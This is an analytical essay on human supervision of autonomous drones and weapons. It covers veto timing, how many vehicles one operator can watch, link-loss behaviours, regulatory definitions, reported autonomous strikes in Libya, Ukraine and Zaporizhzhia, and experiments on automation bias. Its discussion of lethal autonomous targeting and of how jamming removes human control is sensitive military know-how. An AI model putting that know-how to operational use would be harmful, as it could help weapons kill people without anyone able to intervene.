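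These defences shaped the idea of a human on the loop, but many uncrewed vehicles lack the features that made it workable. The supervisor of a distant drone can't walk over and cut its power. The drone may also be looking for trucks or soldiers in a town, where far more of the objects it encounters are harmless than on a missile's path to a warship. However, the remote supervisor is safer, and so has less reason to let the weapon fire than a sailor, who may die after wrongly vetoing an engagement.

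### The intervention time

To stop an action, a supervisor has to notice it, understand it, decide and send the command. A veto is possible only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(send) < *T*,

where *T* is the intervention time, from the moment the machine's intention becomes visible to the moment its action can no longer be stopped. Scharre mentions two common sources of delay, which are slow communications and the time a person needs to realise that something is wrong and work out a remedy.

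Suppose a target approaches a ship at 300 metres a second. The radar detects it at 6 kilometres, and the ship must engage it by 3 kilometres. The target covers the distance between these points in 3,000 / 300 = 10 seconds. If the supervisor needs two seconds to notice the alert, four to understand it, one and a half to decide and half a second to send the command, a veto takes eight seconds, which leaves two to spare.

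That calculation assumes the alert appears at the moment of detection. If the computer takes three seconds to classify the target, the target is 5.1 kilometres away when the alert appears, and only seven seconds remain. The same supervisor, with the same gun, now misses the deadline by one second.

The time available for a veto also depends on when the computer fires. A system that fires as soon as it has classified the target leaves almost no time, even if it could safely have waited another seven seconds. To preserve the veto, designers have to make the system signal that it is about to fire and then wait. But waiting until the last moment may leave no time for a second shot if the first one misses.

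A better sensor can give the supervisor more warning. The detection range must be at least 3 kilometres plus the target's speed multiplied by the time the supervisor needs, so 20 seconds of warning at 300 metres a second would take a range of 9 kilometres. Faster missiles leave less time. A missile that flies at 1,700 metres a second, about five times the speed of sound, covers the original 3 kilometres in under two seconds. The ship would have to detect it at 20 kilometres to give the supervisor ten seconds.

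The same condition applies to steering. A survey boat that moves at 5 metres a second and announces each turn 100 metres ahead gives its supervisor a comfortable 20 seconds to intervene. Scharre calls an inattentive person's ability to grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed "merely the illusion of control". He thinks a wheel and brake could add real safety in a slow car with an attentive supervisor.

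In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) recommend putting a human on the loop where human decisions may be too slow and not every action needs approval. They reserve human in the loop for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. The advice is sensible for an aircraft that makes many small, correctable movements, since the supervisor can watch the general course and give new guidance. It is weaker for a single irreversible action, because a person who is too slow to approve it will usually also miss the chance to veto it.

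### One supervisor with many vehicles

Supervising by exception also lets one person look after several vehicles. Researchers on human–robot interaction call the number that one person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it as

*fan-out = NT / IT + 1*.

*NT* is the neglect time, how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. *IT* is the interaction time, how long the operator must then spend on it before it can continue alone. While one vehicle works unattended, the operator can deal with *NT / IT* others, and the 1 in the formula is the unattended vehicle.

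If a search drone can work alone for 120 seconds (*NT*) and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention (*IT*), the fan-out is 120 / 30 + 1 = 5. In practice, drones also wait because the operator is busy with another drone or has not yet noticed that they need help. Adding this waiting time (*WT*) to the interaction time gives *NT / (IT + WT) + 1*. With an average wait of 30 seconds, the fan-out falls to 120 / 60 + 1 = 3.

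A fan-out of five leaves the operator no spare attention, because each drone needs 30 seconds of it in every 150-second cycle. Even with three drones and the 30-second wait, the operator is busy for 90 seconds of every 180. If one drone signals an attack with a ten-second intervention time while the operator is occupied with another, those ten seconds may well pass before the operator looks.

The formula can also overstate how many highly automated vehicles one person can supervise. If the neglect time rises to 30 minutes and the interaction time stays at 30 seconds, the fan-out is 61. But neglect time usually measures how long a vehicle keeps performing its task, and a drone that has mistaken a bus for a tank may go on flying, tracking and reporting normally, so nothing would trigger a request for help. Fan-out therefore estimates how many vehicles a person can keep working, not how many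 targets the person can check.

Simultaneous alerts make it harder for the supervisor to intervene in time. Two drones that each need eight seconds of the supervisor's attention, and each allow ten seconds for a veto, are manageable if their alerts come one after the other. If both alerts appear together, the supervisor finishes with the first drone after eight seconds and the second after sixteen, six seconds past its deadline. A veto can therefore be impossible at times even when the supervisor's average workload is light.

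### Summaries, lost stop commands and swarms

A supervisor with many vehicles often sees only a summary, such as "12 drones active, 9 engaging, all normal". The supervisor can stop the mission, and probably would if the map showed drones outside their area. But the summary does not show what the nine drones are attacking, so the supervisor is on the loop for the mission but, in practice, out of the loop for target selection. A stop button for each drone would help only if the screen also let the supervisor tell a wrong target from a right one in time.

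A stop command fails if it arrives too late or never reaches the vehicle. Designers can prepare for a lost connection by having the ground station send a signal every few seconds and programming the vehicle to stop when the signals cease. If the station sends one every five seconds and the vehicle stops after three missed signals, the vehicle runs unsupervised for about 15 seconds. The human is still only on the loop, because the station's computer sends the signals whether or not anyone is watching. If the operator has to press a button to send each signal, the vehicle stops when the operator does nothing, so the human is in the loop.

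Military users may dislike a safeguard that stops drones when they lose contact, because it lets an enemy stop every drone with a jammer. But if the drones continue without contact, jamming takes the human out of the loop. Limits on time and area, such as those the Pentagon requires, are a compromise because they restrict what an unreachable weapon can do without letting a jammer stop it immediately. For a survey boat, stopping is usually the better choice, unless it is in a shipping lane.

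A swarm complicates the stop command further because its drones share information and divide targets among themselves, so the assignments may change between the supervisor's last look at the screen and the command. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian outlet RTVI that operators could either approve each strike or have a "red button" to stop a drone in time, but RTVI's *«Нашелся крайний»* reports that he sees swarm tactics as an obstacle to this.

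Suppose 40 drones are attacking an ammunition depot and one of them turns towards an ambulance. If the supervisor can only halt the whole swarm, saving the ambulance means calling off 39 attacks that may be entirely lawful. A supervisor who isn't certain will be reluctant to do that. If the swarm is protecting a convoy from other drones, halting it could kill more people than the mistake would.

A complete halt suits a failure that affects every drone at once. Scharre warns that identical weapons are likely to share a software flaw, so militaries should consider the damage that all of them could do together. If all 40 drones begin to misidentify ambulances, stopping them one at a time would be too slow. A swarm's supervisor therefore needs both a way to stop every drone and a way to exclude a single target or area.

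### The argument from speed

In 2026, several public figures argued that faster combat makes the move from human in the loop to human on the loop unavoidable. David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made this case in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas article adapted from a talk he gave in June. He argues that hypersonic missiles, jamming and drone swarms leave too little time for a person to assess each threat and respond. He therefore expects people to set the rules in advance, monitor the system and step in if something goes wrong. His example is a British or French warship, perhaps in the Strait of Hormuz, with only seconds to respond to a swarm.

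In 2014, Omand chaired a commission that thought it impossible to program autonomous weapons for ground operations in line with the Geneva Conventions. He now believes that commanders could give numerical weights to considerations such as military effect, expected civilian harm and confidence in the identification. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site that covered his interview with The Guardian, reports that he has six such variables in mind and would adjust them for each operation. The system would log the weights, and the commander who set them would be accountable. Omand thinks a decision made this way could be easier to examine afterwards than a soldier's three-second decision under fire.

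Speed also removes the time to veto. In the ten-second example, a person vetoing the shot has to notice, understand and decide within the same deadline as a person approving it. Moving the human from in to on the loop only changes what happens when time runs out, so that the ship fires instead of holding its fire. That may well save the ship, but it does not preserve human judgement over the shot.

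Omand largely concedes this for individual decisions, telling The Guardian that people would have no time to make them in the heat of battle. He still calls the arrangement human oversight because people set the parameters and supervise the mission. Setting parameters is a form of control, but people can also set them for weapons that nobody can stop. A human is on the loop only if they can intervene, which depends on how long the engagement lasts. A supervisor can halt a defensive gun that misbehaves over an hour, but a swarm attack that lasts 15 seconds may end before anyone can stop it.

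BAE Systems' *What is autonomous engagement* takes the argument from speed further. It states that human decisions are too slow for the seconds available in terminal homing, and concludes that full autonomy removes the technological need for a human either in or on the loop. BAE sells weapons, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning about time is more consistent than promising that a human can supervise within the same few seconds.

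In *Autonomous AI warfare*, Dix (2026) criticises the British armed forces minister, Al Carns, for saying both that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". Dix calls this self-contradictory, and it is if meant as a rule for every use of force. Carns could have meant a system with several modes, like the Phalanx, but then the important question is who may switch modes and under what conditions.

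If people cannot intervene during an engagement, they have to exercise control beforehand. Deveraux (2026), a US military monograph, proposes a framework for using lethal autonomous weapons based on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. It would train and certify the people who plan for or use such weapons. Omand's moral weights belong to the same approach. Chris Cole, the director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, rejects the weights because he thinks AI only processes data and can't distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. His objection is too sweeping for a missile over open sea, where there may be few civilians to recognise. It is much stronger in a city, because a high weight on civilian harm doesn't help if the software fails to recognise the civilians.

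The argument from speed also applies mainly to defence. A ship has to respond before an incoming missile hits it, but an attacker who has found a parked truck can often take another minute to look at it. Some targets do appear only briefly, and jamming may cut the link before anyone has decided whether to attack. But a jammed link that prevents a human from approving an attack also prevents a human on the loop from stopping it.

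## Human out of the loop, where nobody can or does intervene

People who call a human "out of the loop" may mean that the machine needs nobody, that nobody is watching it, or that nobody can intervene. These are often, but not always, true at the same time.

Suppose a drone photographs a forest on three mornings, using the same software each time. On Monday the pilot watches the whole flight with a hand near the controls. On Tuesday the pilot leaves the console running and goes for coffee. On Wednesday the pilot stays at the console, but the drone flies behind a ridge that blocks the radio. The drone steers itself on all three days, but on Tuesday nobody is watching it, and on Wednesday nobody can intervene.

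For steering, the pilot is on the loop on Monday, out of it on Tuesday, and out of it on Wednesday while the ridge blocks the signal. So a human isn't out of the loop just because the machine can manage alone or because nobody intervened. Monday's pilot may have watched carefully and found nothing to correct. The remedy depends on why the pilot is out of the loop. A rule about breaks would fix Tuesday's problem, while Wednesday's needs a relay antenna or another route.

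### What each definition depends on

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do without a person, and includes supervised weapons. The standards body ASTM International similarly calls a system autonomous if it can "make decisions independently and self-sufficiently", according to *Autonomous Operations Basics*, an aviation safety article. That wording also allows for a supervisor.

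*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947*, the main EU rulebook for flying civil drones, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". Tuesday's flight probably falls outside this definition, because the pilot had a working link but wasn't there to use it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for civil flying, defines both an autonomous aircraft and an autonomous operation, but only the first definition requires that the pilot be unable to intervene. The entry *autonomous aircraft* in the glossary of ANAC, the Brazilian aviation authority, quotes a 2011 ICAO circular that defines such an aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". In a draft paper for its panel on remotely piloted aircraft, ICAO (2017) repeats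 this definition from a later manual, alongside one for an autonomous operation, in which the aircraft is "operating without pilot intervention". Read literally, the second definition covers Monday's flight if the attentive pilot never touched the controls.

| Definition | Key wording | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM, autonomous system | "make decisions independently and self-sufficiently" | The machine needs nobody |
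| Department of Defense, autonomous weapon system | "can select and engage targets without further intervention" | The machine needs nobody |
| Human Rights Watch, out of the loop | "without any human input or interaction" | Nobody takes part |
| ICAO, autonomous operation | "without pilot intervention" | Nobody intervenes, whether or not anyone could |
| ANAC, quoting ICAO on autonomous aircraft | "does not allow pilot intervention" | Nobody can intervene |
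| European Commission, autonomous operation | "without the remote pilot being able to intervene" | Nobody can intervene |

Other papers on ICAO's website use looser definitions. ICAO's *frequently used terms*, part of a toolkit for drone regulators, describes some aircraft as "pre-programmed" to fly "without intervention", which could mean that they need none or that they permit none. An industry paper for ICAO's 2019 assembly describes a fully autonomous aircraft as having a mission and no human actively operating it during the flight, so a supervised aircraft would qualify. Another ICAO assembly paper explains "fully autonomous" as "with no human involvement", but its example is autonomous cargo drones in Canada that would rely on a central operations control centre, which would presumably have human staff.

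The choice of definition can decide which rules apply. ICAO's 2011 circular excluded fully autonomous operations and any other aircraft that nobody can manage in real time. An ordinary remotely piloted aircraft that lost its link mid-flight might then count as autonomous and fall outside the rules just when it had become more dangerous. The 2017 draft proposed new definitions to make clear that lost-link flight stayed within the panel's scope.

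In its guidance in *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, explains that a phase of flight is not an autonomous operation merely because the pilot has lost the link or can't intervene after starting an emergency procedure. EASA also distinguishes autonomous operations from automatic ones, in which the aircraft follows programmed instructions and the pilot can intervene at any time, so a human can be on the loop.

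The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* has a slightly different exception, which covers a "pre-programmed emergency procedure" such as an automatic return home after link loss. A drone that loses its link and carries on with its deliveries is clearly exempt under the European guidance, but under the British wording it is exempt only if carrying on counts as an emergency procedure.

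These exceptions make sense for a regulator, who must decide before take-off what kind of operation to permit. But while the link is down, the pilot is still out of the loop for steering, however the regulator classifies the flight.

### How a vehicle changes category during a mission

In a regional paper for the Asia-Pacific, ICAO (2017) counts remotely piloted aircraft as autonomous "during autonomous phases of flight", so an aircraft can enter and leave the category in the air. For example, a cargo drone's pilot might take off by hand and be in the loop for steering. The pilot then switches on the stored route and watches the map, and is now on the loop. When the drone passes through a valley without radio coverage, the pilot is out of the loop until the signal returns. Near the destination, the drone circles until the pilot approves the landing, which puts the pilot back in the loop,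 but only for starting the descent.

A vehicle's category can change because a person switches modes or leaves the console, because the link fails, or because time passes. A supervisor who can cancel a parachute drop is on the loop until the parcel leaves the aircraft and out of the loop after that, even with the same screen and a perfect connection.

Partial link failures are harder to classify, because a link carries commands one way and pictures the other. If only the pictures stop, the operator can still halt the vehicle but cannot see whether it needs halting. This is enough control to stop a survey boat, but not enough information to judge a target. If only the commands stop, the human is out of the loop, because the operator can see a mistake happening but cannot intervene.

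The operator may also learn of the change late. When the video freezes, the operator can take several seconds to realise that the truck on the screen is no longer where it seems to be. During those seconds, the operator believes a veto is still possible.

### What vehicles do when the link fails

Designers and operators decide before launch how a vehicle should behave without its link. The common choices are to return, hold, continue or attack.

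| Behaviour | What the vehicle does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Goes back to its launch point or another stored place | It runs out of power on the way, or leads an enemy to its crew |
| Hold | Hovers, circles or stops, and waits for the signal | It runs out of power while waiting, or blocks other traffic |
| Continue | Finishes the stored mission | Nobody can respond to anything new |
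| Attack | Strikes a target or searches for one | Nobody can call off the attack |

Small civil drones usually return to the launch point, often climbing first to clear trees and buildings, so they need enough power in reserve for the trip. A drone 6 kilometres out that flies at 12 metres a second needs 500 seconds to get back in still air, but 750 seconds against a wind of 4 metres a second. A ten-minute reserve would cover the first trip but not the second. If the launch point is a ship, it may also move during the flight.

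Holding gives the link a chance to recover, and many vehicles combine it with another behaviour, such as circling for two minutes and then going home. Continuing suits a drone that maps empty moorland better than it suits a delivery drone when the police have closed the street below since take-off.

In all of these cases the human is out of the loop for steering, but for an armed vehicle the more important function is target selection. An armed drone that returns or holds selects no targets. If it finishes an attack on a target a person chose, the human is out of the loop only for the final approach. If it starts looking for targets once the link fails, the human is out of the loop for both critical functions, selecting targets and attacking them. Under the first version of the Pentagon's directive, from 2012, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles were not to select and engage targets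 after communications failed unless an authorised operator had already selected those targets.

A vehicle's category during link loss therefore depends on a setting that has no effect while the link works. Two drones that differ only in this setting could fly the same patrol, both waiting for approval before each strike, but behave in opposite ways when jammed.

### Undersea vehicles without a continuous link

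Many undersea vehicles normally operate without a link to an operator. Radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, so a submerged vehicle can't use a satellite. Sound carries further but travels at only about 1,500 metres a second and conveys little data. A message to a submersible 15 kilometres away takes ten seconds, and the reply takes another ten. A cable can link a vehicle to a nearby ship, but it limits how far the vehicle can go.

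A survey submersible might dive for four hours, then surface to send its position and receive new instructions. At 1.5 metres a second, it covers almost 22 kilometres between contacts. Its supervisor can change the route at each contact but is out of the loop throughout each dive. It would be accurate to call the supervisor "on the loop every four hours", but the supervisor could not intervene if a diver were in the submersible's path during a dive.

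The European exception for link loss would fit such a vehicle badly. EASA's guidance applies to aircraft, where losing the command link is a failure, whereas the submersible's owners know before launch that they won't be able to intervene. If the EU definition applied at sea, these dives would surely count as autonomous operations.

A human can be in the loop even without a continuous link. A submersible that finds a possible mine can surface, send a sonar image and wait for permission to place a charge. The exchange may take an hour, which matters little for an object lying on the seabed but would be too slow against a moving submarine. Whether people can stay in the loop underwater therefore depends on how quickly the task must be done, as well as on the technology.

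### Mines, Harpy and weapons sent to search an area

A pressure-plate mine meets all three meanings of "out of the loop". A person who never sees the victim sets the conditions for the explosion, and a device carries them out. Some people hesitate to call the mine autonomous because the victim sets it off, so it doesn't seem to select anything, but it differs from a more advanced weapon mainly in how narrow the conditions are.

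Sea mines show how gradual that difference is. Some respond to a ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure as it passes. The American CAPTOR, a capsule moored in deep water, detected submarines by their sound and released a homing torpedo at one. Like other mines, it stayed where it was laid, but it also distinguished between types of vessel, and its torpedo pursued the target. By contrast, a soldier who watches the road and fires a command-detonated mine by pressing a switch is in the loop.

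Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the standard example of a flying weapon with the human out of the loop. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there, and if it detects a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, it dives into the source without anyone approving that particular target. The same manufacturer's later Harop looks much like Harpy but carries a camera and a link to an operator, who can choose a target or break off an attack.

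Anti-radar missiles also home in on signals, but few people object to them as autonomous weapons, and one reason is their short flight time. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second for two minutes covers 36 kilometres, usually towards a radar that its crew has already detected and probably selected as the target. A munition that circles at 50 metres a second for two hours covers 360 kilometres and may attack a radar that was switched off at launch, so its crew has selected only a type of target and a place to look for it.

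A homing weapon launched at an area may or may not count as human out of the loop, depending on whether the crew chose the target. If a crew fires a missile at a patch of sea where its scouts have just counted a single ship, the crew has in effect chosen the target. If several ships are in the patch, the missile's seeker selects one. The missile is identical in both cases, so classifying it requires knowing what else was in the area and whether the crew knew.

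### The choices people still make

When a human is out of the loop for target selection, people still decide whether to launch the weapon, where and for how long it may search, and what type of object it may attack. They do not choose the particular target or the moment of attack, and they cannot change their minds after launch.

The choices that remain can matter as much as the quality of the software. Suppose a munition is looking for military trucks and has a 1 percent chance of mistaking any civilian truck it meets for one. If it meets *n* civilian trucks before it finds a real target, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance that it attacks a civilian truck is

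*P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ*.

If a munition has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each civilian truck for a target, and its mistakes are independent, the risk of at least one mistake is about 18 percent on a country road with 20 civilian trucks and about 87 percent near a town with 200. If a commander halves the search time on the country road and the munition meets only ten, the risk falls to about 10 percent. Real mistakes are rarely independent, because software that misreads one truck will probably misread others of the same model. Still, a commander who knows the error rate and the traffic can estimate the danger without seeing the trucks.

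Lawyers disagree about whether these earlier choices are enough to hold someone responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, argues that they leave a gap in responsibility. Once an enemy has jammed a drone, only what people entered before launch can count towards liability. The software, however, was trained to recognise a category of target and not the actual target. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is observing it. He also reports the opposing view that those who deploy a weapon remain responsible for the damage it causes and for taking precautions beforehand.

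His argument depends largely on the word "unforeseeably". A commander who sends the munition to the town with 200 civilian trucks could have foreseen the result, and can be blamed without a theory of machine intent. The gap is more serious when the software fails in a way its users could not have predicted.

### Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Three attacks feature most often in claims that weapons have already selected human targets, or objects near people, with nobody in control. The evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

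The earliest case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones had pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops and their supply convoys there the year before. The panel attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft or to lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. It added that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator.

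The passage does not establish that an autonomous weapon hunted people, although many news reports presented the episode as the first time one had. It names several kinds of weapon without matching any of them to a particular strike, and it does not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Its description of how the drone could attack is not evidence that the drone attacked that way on a given day. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button.

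In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested ten fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers at Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, two years earlier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area, he said. He also said the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video.

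If that is accurate, people chose the field and the time but had no part in what the drones did next, so the human was out of the loop in every sense. But the account comes from a drone maker, who may benefit from a reputation for advanced drones. Without video from the drones, someone must also have established the deaths by other means, perhaps with a second drone overhead. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the killings as fact and does not explain how anyone counted the dead. The test may well have happened as described, but nobody has confirmed it independently.

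In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion article that relays reporting by The New York Times, says that Ukrainian investigators and outside experts examined the wreckage. They found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer suited to image recognition, and no parts for remote piloting. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the area and that its software then selected its target.

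The missing parts are good evidence that nobody could intervene after launch. It is a further inference that the software chose the target, because a computer of this kind can pick out a target but can also navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, or home in on a point that someone marked on a map beforehand. Help Net Security is careful to write that the software "reportedly" made the selection. The investigators also belong to a country at war with Russia, although that does not make their reading of the wreckage wrong.

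According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, so they had chosen "a target category, not a victim". If they meant this particular station, they came close to choosing the target themselves and left the software to find the tank. If any tank in the district would do, the software had many more targets to choose from.

He also reports that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. If so, the software did not target those people either. The drone was apparently heading for a tank, and they died because it steered badly. A human operator with a working link might have flown it over the roof, or might have hit the tanks as planned with the civilians just as close.

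### Telling the categories apart from outside

An armed drone with a camera, a computer and a radio can fall into any of the three categories, depending on its software settings. In all three cases, a witness on the ground sees only a drone flying into a truck.

Physical evidence can sometimes prove that the human was out of the loop, but it can hardly ever prove the opposite. A drone without a receiver cannot take orders after launch, so its crew was out of the loop from then on. A receiver proves very little, because the crew may not have used it. A transmission during the attack shows that a link existed, but not that anyone approved the target. Radio silence does not rule out that a person selected the target before launch.

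When an expendable drone flies under jamming, it is often impossible to verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards, because its explosive destroys much of the evidence. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says this of drones under jamming in general, which is too strong, since a memory chip can survive a crash and a reusable drone may bring its recordings home. The side that launched the drone usually has any surviving recordings, and it may have reasons not to share them.

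Statements by manufacturers and armies are not reliable evidence of whether a human was in the loop. Kokhanovskyy had a product to promote when he described drones that needed no operator, and STM, which insisted that an operator had to press a button, was protecting its reputation. STM's statement and the UN panel's description could both be accurate if the Kargu-2 had one mode that required an operator and another that did not.

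Militaries could keep a signed, time-stamped record of every approval and let inspectors compare it with the strikes. This would be much better evidence than a press release, but it would show only that someone pressed a button, not whether that person had looked at the target. Inspectors could also check that a drone's software waits for approval before each attack, but the crew could load a different version before the next mission.

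## Experiments and accidents that show how well people approve and supervise

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also use "out of the loop" to describe a supervisor who has lost track of what the machine is doing or what is happening around it, even if the stop button still works and is within reach. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, go further and count supervisory control and monitoring themselves as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. In their usage, the operator of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode is out of the loop, although the definitions for weapons place that operator on the loop.

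Wilson and colleagues distinguish a control loop, which carries commands to a machine, from an information loop, which keeps a person up to date. Someone can be in one without being in the other. A pilot whose command link has failed may still receive all the drone's sensor data. An officer who approves strikes from a list of names can stop any strike but may know almost nothing about the people on the list.

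The "out-of-the-loop performance problem" concerns the information loop. People who suddenly have to take over a job from a machine they have been watching tend to do it worse than people who were doing it all along.

### How supervisors lose track

In a set of lecture slides, Endsley splits the problem into detecting that something has failed and understanding what state the system is in. People can misunderstand the system's state even when nothing has failed. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, whose crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 145 knots, that angle would mean about 850 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have been descending almost four times too fast while the autopilot followed its settings.

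This is partly because people remember and understand what they work out for themselves better than what they only watch. A pilot who watches a computer fly around a storm may notice only that the line on the map bends, whereas planning the route would have taught them where the storm is.

Complacency makes people worse at supervising automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people several flight tasks at once and automated one of them. The participants missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did much better when monitoring the automation was their only task, which suggests that complacency is partly a sensible way for busy people to divide their attention, by looking less at a system that has been reliable.

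Supervisors also lose skill without practice, but this takes months, and experiments usually last an afternoon, which is too short to show it. When a failure occurs, a supervisor who is out of practice and has lost track of what the vehicle is doing uses up more of the time available to intervene.

### Takeover after the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the problem with a navigation task that required route decisions. Some participants worked unaided, and some received recommendations from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend actions. For others, the system acted only with their consent, acted unless they vetoed it, or acted entirely alone. These last three arrangements correspond closely to a human in, on and out of the loop.

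The system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had lost more awareness of the situation took longer. They had generally seen the information on the screen but understood it less well. The loss of awareness was greatest under full automation, and Endsley and Kiris blamed it on the change from active to passive processing of information.

A single experiment with a navigation task is weak evidence about drones, so the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) is more useful. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of these reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Without ties, it is

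*τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs)*,

where *C* counts the pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the pairs they put in opposite orders. Four degrees of automation make six pairs. If performance improves with more automation in five pairs and worsens in one, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
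| Performance after people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore went with better routine work and worse takeovers. The team called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was among the clearer cases, with a τ of −0.84 for takeover. The takeover results varied a lot, however. Three of the nine were at or very near zero, and one was positive.

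The trade-off looked steepest where the software went from analysing information to choosing an action. An armed drone's software would cross that boundary if it went from outlining every vehicle in the picture to recommending one to attack. The average τ for takeover across this boundary was −0.90. Going by the individual results, though, only two of the six experiments that crossed it measured takeover, so the idea is plausible but has very little data behind it.

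Ranks also don't show how large the losses are. Suppose automation saves 5 seconds on each routine decision and adds 60 seconds at each failure. It saves time overall if fewer than one decision in 13 ends in a failure. That would be very worthwhile for a survey boat, but a weapon's failure may destroy an airliner, which no amount of saved time would make up for.

In a later experiment, reported in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people performed a control task under different divisions of labour between person and machine. Having the machine carry out actions helped in normal operation but hurt recovery when the system failed. Having it choose between options was associated with better awareness of the situation. This suggests that which part of a job is automated can matter more than how much of it is.

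### Consent and exception with simulated drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) used simulated uncrewed aircraft to compare manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve participants searched for targets using one, two or four aircraft. The computer's advice was always right for half of them and right 95 percent of the time for the other half, but nobody told them which group they were in.

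Management by consent, in which a person approves the computer's proposals, had some clear performance advantages over both doing everything by hand and watching the computer act. This result is encouraging for people who want a human in the loop. But the effects on workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of aircraft and the quality of the advice, and only six people worked with each version of the advice.

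Cummings and Mitchell gave each operator four simulated aircraft and a timetable of targets to destroy, and tested four levels of decision support. When the workload was low, the operators' strategies worked well at all four levels. Explicit recommendations unexpectedly caused trouble, because operators who could also request later arrival times became preoccupied with perfecting the whole schedule. Those who managed by exception showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

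In a third experiment, reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 professional pilots flew a simulator while watching a panel of lights and gauges and attacking targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon. In another, the computer did all of it, so the pilot no longer decided whether to fire. Pilots responded to the panel faster when they controlled the weapon (3.28 seconds on average, against 3.81), but they followed the flight path more accurately when the computer fired.

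Hancock concludes that pilots should keep the final decision on weapon release. There may be good reasons for that, but a half-second advantage on a side task, alongside worse steering, is weak evidence. The pilots also reported no difference in workload. They caught nearly all of the computer's wrong weapon choices, but the experimenter had warned them that he would ask how many targets the system had correctly destroyed. Each automated trial lasted six minutes and contained six targets, so the pilots had little time to become bored.

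Routine performance fell as automation increased in only one experiment in the meta-analysis, which also used simulated drones and had people plan routes for several aircraft (Calhoun and colleagues, 2009). Together, the drone experiments moderately support management by consent with a few vehicles, but they do not show that it would keep working through a shift with 60 proposals an hour.

### Approving a wrong recommendation

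Takeover experiments mostly test how well people supervise. A person who approves recommendations faces another danger, a wrong recommendation that looks like all the others. *Automation*, a NASA report on decision aids, explains that companies introduced many of these aids to reduce human error.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake that people make with automated aids. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's bad advice although better information is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in a simple flight simulation with student participants. All the participants had gauges that were always right, and were told so. Some also had an automated aid, which they knew to be very reliable but not perfect.

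When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges on the same screen contradicted, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases, and in those cases their approval failed as a check.

A targeting experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) more closely resembles approving strikes. Participants matched enemy units with friendly ones that could attack them. Some aids listed every possible pairing in order of priority, and others showed only the best three or the single best. According to a summary in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), participants decided significantly faster with reliable advice than they did manually, but not significantly more accurately. In the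 original paper, wrong advice from the more reliable version of the software reduced accuracy more with aids that recommended an attack than with one that only organised the information.

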